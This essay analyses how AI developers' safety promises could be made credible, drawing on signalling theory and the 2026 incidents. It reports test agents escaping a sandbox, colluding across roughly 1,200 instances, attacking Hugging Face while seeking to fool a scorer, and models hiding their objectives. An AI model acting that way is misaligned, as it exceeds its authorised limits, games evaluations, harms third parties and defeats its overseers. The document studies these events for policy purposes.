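# Audits, shutdown powers and binding rules: what would make AI developers' safety promises credible

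## Why a developer's safety promise is hard to believe

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI are also frontier developers, and Chinese firms such as Moonshot are close behind. These companies sell a technology that they themselves call dangerous. Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that a company must file before it first sells shares to the American public. Nolan (2026) picked out the passage from some 94 pages of risks in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

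Because of those risks, the companies promise to test a model before release by running evaluations that measure what it can do and how it behaves. They promise to protect the model from theft and to keep it inside the environment where they test it. They also promise to withhold the model, or some of its functions, if the tests come out badly. Some promises go further and cover halting a training run or taking a model out of use.

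Developers make these promises to customers and the public in blog posts and policy documents, to investors in filings, and to governments. For example, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the US government and several developers. Rivals also pay attention to them. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, points out that a company can more easily be cautious when it knows that others are, and that otherwise companies will cut corners to avoid falling behind.

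### Three reasons for doubt

Brundage also lists what an outsider would need to be confident of. The two items that matter most for promises are that the developer's statements about risks and safeguards are complete and accurate, and that others would see a turn toward harmful plans early enough to act. Outsiders mostly lack that confidence, for three reasons that call for different remedies.

Outsiders cannot see for themselves whether a model is dangerous, because the software sits on the company's own servers and the company knows far more about it than anyone else. Brundage compares this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. A car is much simpler than a frontier model, yet regulators took years to establish that Volkswagen's diesels polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. An AI company may not know the facts either, so it can make a false statement about safety in good faith.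 Nolan reports that Anthropic conceded in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic said that its ability to measure how well the models are aligned (how far their behavior matches what the company intends) may decline as a result.

Outsiders also cannot see what the company does. On June 27, 2026, a security tool at OpenAI raised an alarm about odd network activity. Staff traced it to a running evaluation in which AI agents (models set up to act on their own, such as by executing code) were misusing an internal server. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI made this decision public two months later, in a technical report. Until then, a customer who had read OpenAI's assurances in June could not have known about the alarm or how staff had responded.

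A sincere promise that everyone can check may still fail because the company's incentives have changed by the time the promise falls due. Suppose a developer announces in January that it will hold back any model that fails a certain test. No such model exists yet, so the promise requires no sacrifice. In October a model fails the test, a rival has just released something better than anything the developer sells, and the board is raising money. The developer may have been honest in January, but keeping its word would now be very expensive. A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe the company will keep even in those circumstances, and most of the theory about such commitments concerns who loses what, and when.

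### What a delay costs

Anthropic's decision to sell shares has made some of the relevant figures public. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to a Bloomberg figure cited by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If the 80% share held for that quarter, models less than six months old were bringing in about $4.5 billion a month. Delaying a new model by a month would put only part of that at risk, since customers would keep using the older model for a while, but much of the business still depends on having recent models.

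Customers can switch to other models. Yeni Safak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models, which anyone can download for free, trail the closed, paid ones by about four months. On that estimate, a developer that held back a finished model for four months would find its existing product matched by a free one. At Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled 13% of text traffic in April and more than half in August. Anthropic still kept nearly two-thirds of the spending there, which suggests that buyers still pay heavily for the best model and that a developer would lose revenue if it no longer had it.

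Anthropic may already have suffered a similar loss. Its revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter but by only 45% in the third. Thezvi attributes the slowdown mainly to a weak period against OpenAI and others, with several Claude models that users disliked, though he notes that some people blame the season. As far as anyone can tell, caution did not cause the slowdown. But a company that holds back its best model also sells weaker products for a while, and its customers will react in much the same way.

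Anthropic's income depends on how much customers use its models, but most of what it pays to rent chips and servers is fixed. Yeni Safak reports that it has committed at least $417 billion to these rentals since late 2025, nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of early 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that payments to SpaceXAI alone will reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is in place, which Anthropic expects in December. Slower growth could therefore strain Anthropic's cash and raise the risk of default, which NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* lists among the risks in the filing.

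This argument is easy to overstate. Thezvi also notes that Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and that its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of the year. A company in that position can survive a delay of several months, though it would risk its lead, its share price and the terms of its next funding. Those risks create weaker pressure than the threat of bankruptcy, but executives face them every week.

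OpenAI went through such a delay in late September, when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model, saying that the model was not good enough at staying within the scope of what users had authorized. The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17, days before Anthropic's stock market debut and while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI was also behind Anthropic in revenue. In August its annualized revenue was about $40 billion, against more than $65 billion for Anthropic, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TIME cover story. Bloomberg's research arm argued at the time of the delay that delaying a model costs more when customers can buy comparable models elsewhere, according to the Hong Kong news service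 經濟通's *彭博經濟研究：OpenAI推遲模型發布，凸顯人工智能安全競爭成本* (2026), which gives no figure for the loss.

So at least one company has held back a model under pressure, which counts against the cynical view that these companies will always release. But outsiders mostly have OpenAI's word for why it did so. If OpenAI had seen the same test results and decided to release, they would have had no announcement to read.

### The incidents of 2026

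The question became urgent in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full abilities. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, a test environment without internet access. Starting on July 8, they got out through a flaw in a server that supplied them with software packages, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on July 19 and connected it with Hugging Face the next day, about nine days after the attack began. Until then, it did not know that its own models were responsible. It told the public on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026).

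By OpenAI's account, agents had reached the internet without permission as early as May 26, and an internal team noticed around that time. An outage on July 4 followed the June 27 alarm, and responders then found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the package server. They took it offline, fixed the vulnerabilities they knew of, and resumed the cyber evaluations on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. 爱范儿's summary adds that OpenAI already had a tool for monitoring its models' reasoning but had not switched it on because it underestimated the models. That detail is secondhand, but it fits OpenAI's statement that the guardrails on its public products would have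 flagged the activity.

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days at OpenAI's premises. It found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. The attack seems to have been mainly a search for clues about how that scorer worked.

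METR took no payment for this investigation, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could examine and could redact non-public information. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where they flagged it. More importantly, their terms excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. They can therefore speak with some authority about what the agents did, but the public still depends on OpenAI's account of what the company did, including the decision of June 27. METR has since called for fuller inquiries that would trace misbehavior to particular training runs and test whether a developer's fixes address the cause, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident,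 METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Anthropic, Meta and Google then disclosed their own incidents. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that developers often reported such breakouts weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. ITPro has linked several of the incidents, at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, to faulty test setups at a single outside testing firm, Irregular. It would therefore be unfair to treat OpenAI as uniquely careless, and people can discuss June 27 only because of its unusually detailed report. But if the problem is common to the industry, there is reason to doubt other developers' safety promises too.

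California sued OpenAI on November 16. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses the company of having "misled and endangered the public" by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab has identified, and that it has been open about what happened (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has tested the allegations, which include a complaint that the state's subpoenas produced little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*). If that is accurate, even an attorney general with subpoena power was having trouble finding out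 what happened.

### Audit, shutdown capability and binding rule

Most proposals for making safety promises more believable use some mix of audits, shutdown capabilities and binding rules. In an audit, an outside party uses non-public information to verify particular claims and judge the company's practices, in order to make any breach visible. A shutdown capability is the technical ability to halt a model's training, internal use or public service, which lets a developer keep a promise to stop. A binding rule is a duty whose breach an outside body can establish and punish, so that breaking the promise has a consequence.

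The alarm of June 27 is a good test of how far each measure would have gone alone. An auditor with access to OpenAI's security alerts could have learned of the alarm and of the decision to let the evaluation run. OpenAI and Anthropic have both now promised something close to this through embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside the company. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports serious doubts about how independent they would remain. Seeing the decision also would not have reversed it, because an auditor who can only write a report depends on someone with more power to act on it.

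OpenAI's staff considered stopping the run but saw no need, so the ability to stop it did not help. When OpenAI did decide to shut things down, it began by disabling the evaluation on July 20. By July 23 it had reports that all work with the family of research models involved had ended, but it then found one more version still in use, which it shut down on July 29. OpenAI probably could not have kept a promise in July to halt every copy within a day, even if it had wanted to.

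Of the three measures, only a binding rule acts directly on the company's incentives, and it could have made carrying on more expensive. But a regulator has to prove a breach before it can punish the company, and California's complaint about redacted messages suggests how hard that is without an auditor's access. A rule requiring an immediate halt would also have done little good in July, because the company needed nine days to find the last running version of its model.

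## When a cost makes a promise credible

A developer will keep a promise that hurts its business if breaking it would hurt it more, or if it has given up the ability to break it. Economists and political scientists have studied both possibilities for decades, mostly in governments, armies and job applicants. They distinguish the problem of information, whether a company means what it says, from the problem of incentives, whether keeping its word will still be in its interest later. People tend to confuse the two when they ask whether to trust an AI company, but proof that the company is sincere solves only the information problem.

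Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the incentive problem its standard form in their 1977 paper *Rules Rather than Discretion*. In one of their examples, a government wants to keep people from building on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build dams to protect houses there. If people believe this, they don't build there, and no dam is needed. But once houses stand on the plain, the government's best choice is to protect them, so people who foresee this build anyway. This happens even though the government means well and its goals never change.

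AI developers can end up in much the same position. A company may promise to withdraw a model if it proves dangerous. Once thousands of businesses have built products on the model, withdrawing it would hurt all of them, and the company can sincerely argue that a patch would do less damage. Customers who expect the company to choose the patch have no reason to avoid depending on the model.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about bargaining and nuclear strategy, reached the paradoxical conclusion that a party can gain a hold over its opponent by restricting its own choices. An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, so the enemy believes that it will fight. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites Schelling's conclusion and gives the strict test that game theorists use, in which a commitment is credible if keeping it would be the rational choice when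 the time comes.

### A signal that only a careful developer would send

In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but they can see a degree. If studying takes able people less effort than it takes others, there is some level of education that only able people will bother to reach. A degree at that level is then a sign of ability, even if the applicant learned nothing useful. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a study of hiring and entrepreneurship, builds on this reasoning to examine what happens when generative AI makes such signals much easier to produce. The same worry applies to safety reports, because a careless developer can now produce a long, polished one with very little effort.

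Suppose outsiders' trust is worth 10 units to any developer, careful or careless, because it attracts customers and makes regulators less strict. Opening its records to an inspector costs a careful developer 3, mostly in staff time and some risk of leaks. It costs a careless one 12, because the inspector will find problems that lead to lost contracts and lawsuits. The careful developer gains 7 overall and opens its records, while the careless one would lose 2 and keeps them closed. Outsiders can therefore conclude that a developer that opens its records is careful.

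Now suppose that the two developers can instead donate to safety research, at a cost of 3 to either. Both come out ahead by 7, both donate, and the outsider learns nothing. A bigger donation does not help, since at 12 neither of them gives. For an act to separate the two, it must cost the careful developer less than trust is worth and the careless one more:

*cost to the careful developer* < *value of trust* < *cost to the careless developer*

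The left-hand side of this condition is easy to forget. If an inspection delays the careful developer's next model and a rival takes its customers, the inspection might cost it 11, and then neither developer would allow one. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock 2023) points out that a company can send a cheap signal without changing its behavior much, but may be unable to send an expensive one and stay in business.

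### Four kinds of costly signal

A costly signal is an act or statement that is informative because an insincere sender would be unwilling to bear its cost. Its opposite is cheap talk, which the speaker can make or go back on without losing anything. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways a national leader can send a costly signal. Leaders tie their hands by doing something that will hurt them only if they fail to follow through, such as making a public threat that voters will hold them to. They sink costs by spending money at the outset, for example to mobilize troops, that they cannot recover whatever they do next.

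In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although tying their hands makes war more likely. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits him with clearing up a confusion between commitment and signalling. Tying hands changes what a leader will want to do later, whereas a pure sunk cost can only reveal what the leader already wants.

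Costly acts often have other effects too. Slantchev (2005) pointed out in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilizing troops costs money and also improves the chance of winning. In his model, which includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible again. This is a reason to be careful about inferring that a company must be sincere because it has spent a lot.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two kinds differ in two respects: when the sender bears the cost, and whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. Separating these gives four kinds, adding installment costs and reducible costs to Fearon's two. Installment costs come later, whatever the sender does. When the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. Reducible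 costs come at the outset, but the sender can recover some or all of them by following through. For example, a government that builds bomb shelters pays for them upfront, but the shelters reduce its losses if it goes to war.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied the four kinds to AI in 2023, in a policy brief for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does keeping the promise change the cost? | CSET's examples for AI |
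|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, only a sender who breaks the promise pays | Public commitments to test models, votes in international bodies |
| Sunk cost | At the outset | No | Large investments in test facilities, licensing and registration requirements |
| Installment cost | Later | No | Sustained verification of AI systems, tools to account for chips in data centers |
| Reducible cost | At the outset | Yes, a sender who keeps the promise recovers some or all of it | Investment in more interpretable models, commitments to help develop standards |

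Some of these examples work better for governments than for companies. If the law requires every developer to register its models, careless developers register too, so outsiders can't use registration to tell them from careful ones. An interpretable model, meaning one whose inner workings people can follow, may repay its cost by being easier to fix. But the developer gets that benefit whether or not it keeps its safety promises, and Quek's definition requires the sender to recover the cost by keeping its word. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that companies may think about costs differently from governments.

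An escrow better fits the definition of a reducible cost. Patell and Guest suggest that a state could place assets in escrow, recovering them if it kept its commitment and forfeiting them if it didn't. A developer could likewise deposit a billion dollars with a third party and get it back once an auditor confirmed that the company had kept its promise. An honest company would lose only the use of the money in the meantime. Collecting from a dishonest company would not require a lawsuit, but someone would still have to discover the breach. Patell and Guest admit that such arrangements are unfamiliar and largely unprecedented.

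Quek also tested how people react to each kind of cost. In December 2017 he asked 1,707 American adults, recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks, about a country that threatens war over territory. Each participant read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were as follows.

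| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the four kinds of cost, a small cost did not increase credibility. Ratings were slightly lower at a cost of 2 than at 0, but the differences could be due to chance. Quek connects this to Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal can reveal a lack of resolve. Only reducible costs increased credibility at both levels. Installment costs had the weakest effect, with no statistically significant difference between costs of 0 and 10.

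The comparison between kinds of cost is less reliable than it looks. With the cost at 0, all four groups read about a threat that cost the country nothing, yet their average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. That gap is wider than the effect of the highest cost in three of the four experiments, so the wording alone seems to have mattered a lot. Reducible costs also started with the lowest rating and ended level with tying hands. The participants were ordinary Americans judging threats between invented countries, a very different task from an investor or a regulator judging a company's promise to hold a model back. The finding most likely to carry over is that a modest cost adds little credibility.

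### When a promise survives temptation

Whatever form the cost takes, it has to be large enough. A developer that considers only its own interests will keep a promise if

*p* × *F* + *R* > *G*

Here *G* is what the company would gain by breaking the promise, *F* is the penalty for breaking it, and *p* is the probability that somebody detects and punishes the breach. *R* is what the company expects a lasting loss of trust to cost it in money, after allowing for the chance that nobody finds out.

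Suppose that releasing a model early is worth 10 to a company, the penalty is 20, the chance of detection and punishment is 30%, and the expected loss of trust is 2. Breaking the promise costs the company 8 on average and brings in 10, so it releases the model early. If an auditor raises the chance to 50%, the expected cost rises to 12 and the company waits. Doubling the penalty instead would raise the expected cost to 14, which is also enough. But if outsiders have no chance of detecting a breach, neither the penalty nor the company's reputation matters.

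Anthropic's newest models were bringing in an estimated $4.5 billion a month. Suppose that a month's delay would have lost the company a tenth of that, or $450 million, and that a regulator had an even chance of catching and punishing a breach. If the breach caused no loss of trust in the company, only a penalty above $900 million would have made waiting the better choice. The tenth and the even chance are guesses, and *G*, the gain from breaking the promise, would be larger if the company would also have lost its lead by waiting.

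The loss of trust from breaking a promise is hard to estimate, and it may be small where the public most needs a deterrent. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Customers are in a similar position when a developer breaks a promise to hold a model back, because they get a better product. If the same company misused their data, they would be harmed and many would leave. So reputation should protect promises made to customers better than promises made for everyone else's benefit.

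A company's incentive to protect its reputation also depends on its future dealings. A company close to bankruptcy has few left, and one that expects to far outpace every rival may think that customers will have to deal with it whatever its reputation.

Some executives will keep an expensive promise because they think it right, or because their employees would revolt if they broke it. The condition leaves out these motives, so anyone who applies it will sometimes predict a breach that never happens. But outsiders cannot rely on such motives unless they know who will be in charge.

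### What carries over from states to companies

If the United States were about to gain overwhelming power through AI, its rivals might fear for their survival and attack first. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince those rivals that it would leave them alone. They identify two difficulties, the "power shift" and the "type shift", which also apply to companies.

Because of the power shift, a cost that looks large today may look small once AI has made the promiser much stronger. In the condition above, *G* grows while *F* stays the same. A penalty of $100 million would have frightened most AI startups in 2022, but in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic took in that much revenue about every thirteen hours. A penalty set as a share of revenue would keep pace with sales, though it could still fall short of what a company expects to earn from a decisive lead.

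In signalling models, a sender has a "type", such as careful or careless, which usually stays fixed. In practice, a developer's type can shift because its decision-makers may leave, or may want something else once great power is within reach. Suppose a developer opens its books and proves beyond doubt that it is careful today, but each year there is a 20% chance that careless people will take control. If its promise falls due in two years, the chance that careful people will have stayed in control until then is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. No signal sent today can raise that figure unless it also changes who may take control.

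OpenAI went through an abrupt change of this sort. Helen Toner sat on its board when she co-wrote the CSET brief. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, chief executive Sam Altman reportedly confronted her because he thought the paper was too critical of OpenAI and too complimentary about Anthropic. The board dismissed him in November 2023. Within two weeks he was back in charge and she had left the board. Anyone who had counted on that board to hold OpenAI to its promises had to reassess how credible those promises were.

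Patell and Guest's argument against sunk costs also applies to AI developers. An aggressive state has more to gain from reassuring its rivals than a peaceful one, since it wants to reach the point where it can dominate them. It will therefore accept any sunk cost the peaceful state would accept. Suppose, in the earlier example, that trust is worth 15 to the careless developer, which plans to cut corners once regulators relax, and still 10 to the careful one. Both will donate 3, but only the careless developer will donate 12, so no donation of any size can identify the careful one.

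Other parts of Patell and Guest's argument are too pessimistic when applied to companies. No court can enforce a great power's promises, but a company can sign a contract that a court will enforce, so it can bind itself much more firmly. The temptation to break a promise is usually smaller too. Patell and Guest worry about a prize so large that no practical cost could outweigh it, whereas releasing a model a few months early brings in some revenue and market share, which a penalty can exceed. The exception is a developer whose executives believe that the first company to build AI capable of improving itself will win everything. A fine would do little to deter them, so their company would be in much the same position as the states Patell and Guest describe.

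Patell and Guest also show that a moderate, temporary assurance may be enough to stop rivals from attacking if they are unsure whether overwhelming power is possible, or if they expect to catch up. Likewise, a developer's promise to hold back a model may only need to last until its safeguards improve or its customers fix the weaknesses the model could exploit.

### Removing the option

If no cost is large enough to deter a promiser from breaking its word, it can still give up the ability to do so. Patell and Guest call this foreclosure. Unlike tying hands, foreclosure leaves the promiser no later choice, so the size of the temptation doesn't matter.

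A developer could rule out a dangerous use of AI by building systems that lack the dangerous capability, or systems that have it but refuse to use it, even when the operator asks. Lacking the capability would be the firmer guarantee, but dangerous skills may emerge as a by-product as models become more capable in general, and the developer would have to remove or suppress them deliberately. The developer would also give up useful research that draws on the same skills.

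A refusal is weaker still as a promise about the developer's own conduct. Users regularly find ways around refusals, and anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can cheaply undo the training that taught it to refuse. The developer always holds the weights, so it can remove the refusals whenever it likes, though they can still restrain its customers.

Deleting a dangerous model makes a promise credible only if outsiders can know that no copy survived. Patell and Guest think it is especially difficult to prove that no hidden system exists, and that doing so may require outsiders to track large amounts of computing power. In July 2026, OpenAI belatedly discovered that one more version of its model was running, which suggests that even the company may not know whether copies remain. After a thorough deletion, the company would still have the staff and data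 to train a similar model, and a restricted model might help to build an unrestricted successor.

A developer can partly give up its ability to break a promise by sharing control. It could make it impossible to release a model, or run it at full capacity, without an outsider's consent, possibly through limits built into the chips. The company could then not break its promise alone, but the outsider could still be mistaken or be pressured into agreeing.

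### A costly act may bind nothing

CSET's best-known example of a company sending a costly signal is Anthropic's delay in releasing its first Claude model. The brief contrasts the delay with OpenAI's release of GPT-4 alongside a system card, a document about a model's risks and testing. In CSET's view, Anthropic made its commitment to safety more credible by giving up revenue until another company had released a similarly capable product. CSET classed the lost revenue as an installment cost.

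Anthropic writes in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it does not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It says it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. By its account, it began deploying Claude once the gap between the model and the best publicly available ones had narrowed.

The delay was costly, but Anthropic made no promise with it and could have ended it on any day without breaking its word. It published this explanation only in March 2023, when it had already begun deploying the model. Quek separates installment costs that the sender cannot escape from those that it can stop paying, and argues that the second kind may need support from a commitment that ties the sender's hands. Anthropic's delay was of the second kind and had no such commitment behind it.

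The delay is still evidence about the people who ran Anthropic in 2022. They gave up an early lead in a new market, which a company that cared only about revenue would have been unlikely to do. But outsiders could easily read too much into the delay, and some came to believe that Anthropic had a standing policy of releasing only models weaker than the best on the market.

Anthropic's delay in 2022 did not oblige it to withhold or release later models, and it has since done both. *The Deferral Trap*, a CPPPE publication from the University of Maryland, reports that on April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public because of its skill at cyberattacks. About 50 vetted partners received access, The Next Web reports. On June 9, the company released Claude Fable 5, which was significantly more capable than its previous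 releases, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

The Next Web reported that Anthropic filed confidentially on June 1 for a stock market listing at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. Four days later, the company called for leading developers to slow down together but did not offer to pause alone. Restraint had become far more expensive for Anthropic than it was in 2022, when it had only a research model to hold back.

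### Evidence can persuade without being costly

The theory of costly signals applies to claims that outsiders cannot check. A claim they can check can be convincing even if making it costs nothing. A developer that shows an inspector its complete security logs persuades the inspector with the evidence in them. In the example above, opening the books was costly for the careless developer only because they contained evidence against it.

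Where evidence is hard to fake, silence can be informative too. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why in separate papers in 1981. Imagine three developers that have had 0, 5 and 10 serious incidents. If all of them keep quiet, customers can only assume the average for each, which is 5. The developer with no incidents therefore publishes its record. Customers now assume an average of 7.5 for the two that remain silent, so the developer with 5 incidents publishes as well. The last developer can stay silent, but everyone now knows it has the worst record, and no developer had to waste money to reveal this.

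The argument is strong, and it suggests asking developers for records before gestures. But it works only if customers know that the record exists and can tell whether it is complete, and AI developers often fail to meet these conditions. Nobody outside OpenAI knew in July 2026 about the June 27 alarm, so nobody could conclude anything from the company's silence. Publishing can also harm honest developers if the records contain trade secrets or describe security flaws, and then customers can no longer assume that a silent developer has a bad record. Rosenstock suggests judging any signal by how hard it is to send without doing what it stands for. By that test, a log that the company selected and edited itself is a weak signal.

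Evidence also concerns what has already happened. Complete logs could prove that a developer has kept every promise so far, which is some evidence of its character and competence, but they cannot change what it will gain by breaking the next one. To change that, outsiders need either a large enough penalty or a restriction that the company cannot lift. Good evidence makes the penalty more effective by raising *p*.

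### A firm promise may turn out to be wrong

The more firmly a developer binds itself to a promise, the worse off everyone is if the promise was a mistake. This danger is serious in AI, where people disagree about which tests are informative. In a 2023 post, Anthropic argued that methods for detecting and reducing safety problems are hard to plan far ahead, and said it had little attachment to its current plans. But in the same post it announced that it would make commitments, in a form outsiders could follow, to develop models beyond certain levels of capability only if it could meet safety standards.

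The events at OpenAI show how a sensible promise can go wrong. In July 2026, agents escaped from an evaluation that measured a model's full abilities with some safeguards off. Such testing seems prudent, and a developer might well have promised in 2024 to do it before every release. A company bound to the letter of that promise would have had to either repeat a test that had just proved dangerous or never release the model.

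Suppose a developer without a firm promise has a 20% chance of giving in to temptation and doing 50 units of harm, an expected loss of 10. Suppose also that a firm promise has a 30% chance of proving mistaken, and that keeping it would then do 20 units of harm, an expected loss of 6. The firm promise is better. If the chance of a mistake were 60%, the expected loss would be 12, and the developer would do better to keep its options open. Nobody knows the real figures, but the comparison suggests making promises firmest where the harm is severe and the right response is well understood.

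A developer that promises "We will not release a model that fails our security review" can still improve the review. If it instead promises "We will use these five tests", it gives up that flexibility and may have to keep using tests that its models have outgrown. But the looser wording also lets a developer under pressure redefine what it means to fail.

A developer can limit that weakness by deciding in advance how it may change a promise. It could publish every amendment with reasons, let an outside body veto it, and accept a delay of several months before a weaker version takes effect. The old terms could also continue to apply to any model the company has already begun to test. These restrictions would let the company correct a mistake but make it harder to rewrite the promise in the week a model fails. The company would need an emergency exception for cases such as a dangerous test,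 but the exception should only allow it to stop or delay something. If the company could also use the exception to release a model early, it would be most likely to do so when keeping the promise was about to hurt its business.

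## Voluntary promises and how they have fared

A voluntary commitment is a promise that its maker can change or withdraw without anyone else's consent. Most of frontier developers' safety promises are voluntary in this sense, including those they made at the White House.

Developers' freedom to rewrite their promises may matter even more than the absence of a fine. Suppose a developer has promised to hold back any model that fails a certain security test, and its new model fails. Releasing the model anyway would break the promise, but the developer could instead publish a revised policy with an easier test and release the model a week later in full compliance. Nobody can impose a penalty in either case, so *F* in the condition *p* × *F* + *R* > *G* is zero, and only the loss of trust, *R*, can deter the company. That loss is probably smaller after a revision, because the company can describe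 the change as learning from experience.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe how companies can evade voluntary commitments without openly abandoning them. A company can claim to take part but change nothing, do only part of what it promised, or do it in a way nobody can check. They also see advantages in voluntary measures, which let companies try different methods, pursue goals other than avoiding lawsuits, and follow the same practices in countries with different laws.

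### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, the Biden administration obtained eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined in September, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) called the commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation". The reporters O'Brien and Miller noted at the outset that some of the commitments called for outside oversight, but nobody had specified who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

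Wang and colleagues checked what the sixteen companies had done. Because the commitments were too loosely worded to score directly, the researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original text.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | To attack their own models, and have outsiders attack them, in search of dangerous capabilities | 3 |
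| Information sharing | To tell governments and other companies about risks and attempts to get around safeguards | 4 |
| Model weight security | To protect unreleased weights from hackers and insiders | 3 |
| Third-party reporting | To reward outsiders who find and report vulnerabilities | 2 |
| Watermarking and provenance | To help people recognize AI-generated sound and images | 4 |
| Public reporting | To publish capabilities, limitations and safety evaluations | 7 |
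| Research on societal risks | To support safety research, privacy and the protection of children | 4 |
| Society's greatest challenges | To apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer, and to educate workers and citizens | 3 |

A company earned a point on an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the excerpt described. Wang and colleagues ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish.

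The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, which would be 25 and about four of the 30 indicators if they all count equally. Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The six highest scorers, all with at least 60%, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, so the other five averaged a little over half. This looks worrying, because anyone who steals a model's weights can remove its refusals. But some of the eleven mostly don't develop models and had little to protect. Others may have had good security and good reasons not to describe it in public.

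Public reporting was the only one of the eight commitments in which companies promised to disclose anything, so a company could have kept the other seven and still scored zero on them. A point shows that a company published a suitable document, but not what its staff did. The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything, since OpenAI, for example, might have red-teamed its models just as thoroughly if it had never signed.

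The 30 indicators also don't cover keeping a model inside its test environment, which OpenAI failed to do in July 2026. Even if OpenAI had scored perfectly in 2024, Hugging Face could have learned almost nothing from the score about its risk of being attacked by OpenAI's agents.

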